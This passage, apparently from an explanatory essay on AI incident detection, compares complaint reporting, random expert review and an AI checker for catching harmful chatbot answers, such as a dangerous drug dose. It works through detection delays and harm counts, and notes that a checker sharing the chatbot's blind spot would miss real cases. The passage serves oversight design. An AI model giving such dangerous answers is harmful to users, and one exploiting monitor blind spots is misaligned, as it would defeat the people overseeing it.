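Sometimes a single complaint is enough, for example if it includes a conversation in which the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. If the staff read 500 randomly chosen complaints a day, they will take about 20 days on average to find one like this. An AI system that read every complaint could find it on the first day, if it understood why the complaint mattered. In its account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic credited people who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

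People who review complaints one at a time can resolve each one without seeing the pattern. Dai, Raji and their co-authors compare two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led the bureau to take further action. Officials who run the reporting system for vaccines look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have found several that way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a reporting system for AI similar to the medical ones. Any such system still depends on somebody realising that something went wrong.

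#### Checking answers at random

Systematic detection doesn't depend on complaints. Suppose experts check 10,000 randomly chosen answers a day. Then:

average days to the first find = 1 ÷ (answers checked per day × harmful share × share recognised)

If the experts recognise every harmful answer they see, they will take an average of 1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.00001 × 1), or 10 days, to find the first one. They have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within 30 days.

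But experts miss some harmful answers. If they recognise 30 percent of them, roughly the share of planted errors that peer reviewers found, the average rises to 33 days, and at 10 percent it rises to 100 days. They will never find a kind of fault they can't recognise, however many answers they check.

The checks also take a lot of staff time. At five minutes per answer, checking 10,000 answers takes 833 hours, or about a day's work for 100 people. An AI checker could cover far more. If it checked a million answers a day, about ten of them harmful, and recognised 30 percent of the harmful ones, it would find about three a day.

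The checker would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, experts would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms each day along with the three real cases. That is still a tenth of the work of checking 10,000 answers directly. The plan fails if the checker has the same blind spot as the chatbot, because it could then catch almost none of the real cases.

One bad answer doesn't prove a wider fault, but an AI company, unlike a journal, can ask the model similar questions many times that same afternoon and see how often the problem recurs.

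#### How many harmful answers get out

The number of harmful answers depends on their rate as well as on the delay:

harmful answers = harmful answers per day × days until the company fixes the fault

The table counts the answers sent out before detection. Each day that the company then takes to respond adds another 1,000.

| How the company looks for the fault | Days to detection | Harmful answers by then |
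|---|---|---|
| Counts complaints, 100 extra a day | 9 | 9,000 |
| Counts complaints, 1 extra a day | 90,000 | 90 million |
| Sorts complaints by subject, 1 extra a day | 90 | 90,000 |
| Experts check 10,000 answers a day and recognise all harmful ones | 10 | 10,000 |
| Experts check 10,000 answers a day and recognise 30% | 33 | 33,000 |
| AI checks 1 million answers a day and recognises 30% | 0.3 | about 330 |

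The experts check one answer in 10,000 at random, so if they recognise every harmful answer they check, an average of 10,000 harmful answers will go out before they find one. This average is the same however rare the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but produces fewer harmful answers each day.

A company that relies on counting complaints can allow more total harm from a rare fault than from a common one. If the fault in the first row were half as common, it would produce 500 harmful answers and 50 extra complaints a day. The wait would rise from nine days to 36, and 18,000 harmful answers would go out instead of 9,000.

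The same multiplication explains why short delays at AI companies can't be compared directly with long ones at journals. If 20 doctors a year relied on a fabricated trial, it would take 500 years to mislead as many people as the chatbot does in the ten days before the experts' first find. But each of those doctors may treat hundreds of patients, so a fair comparison would also need to include the harm done by each use.
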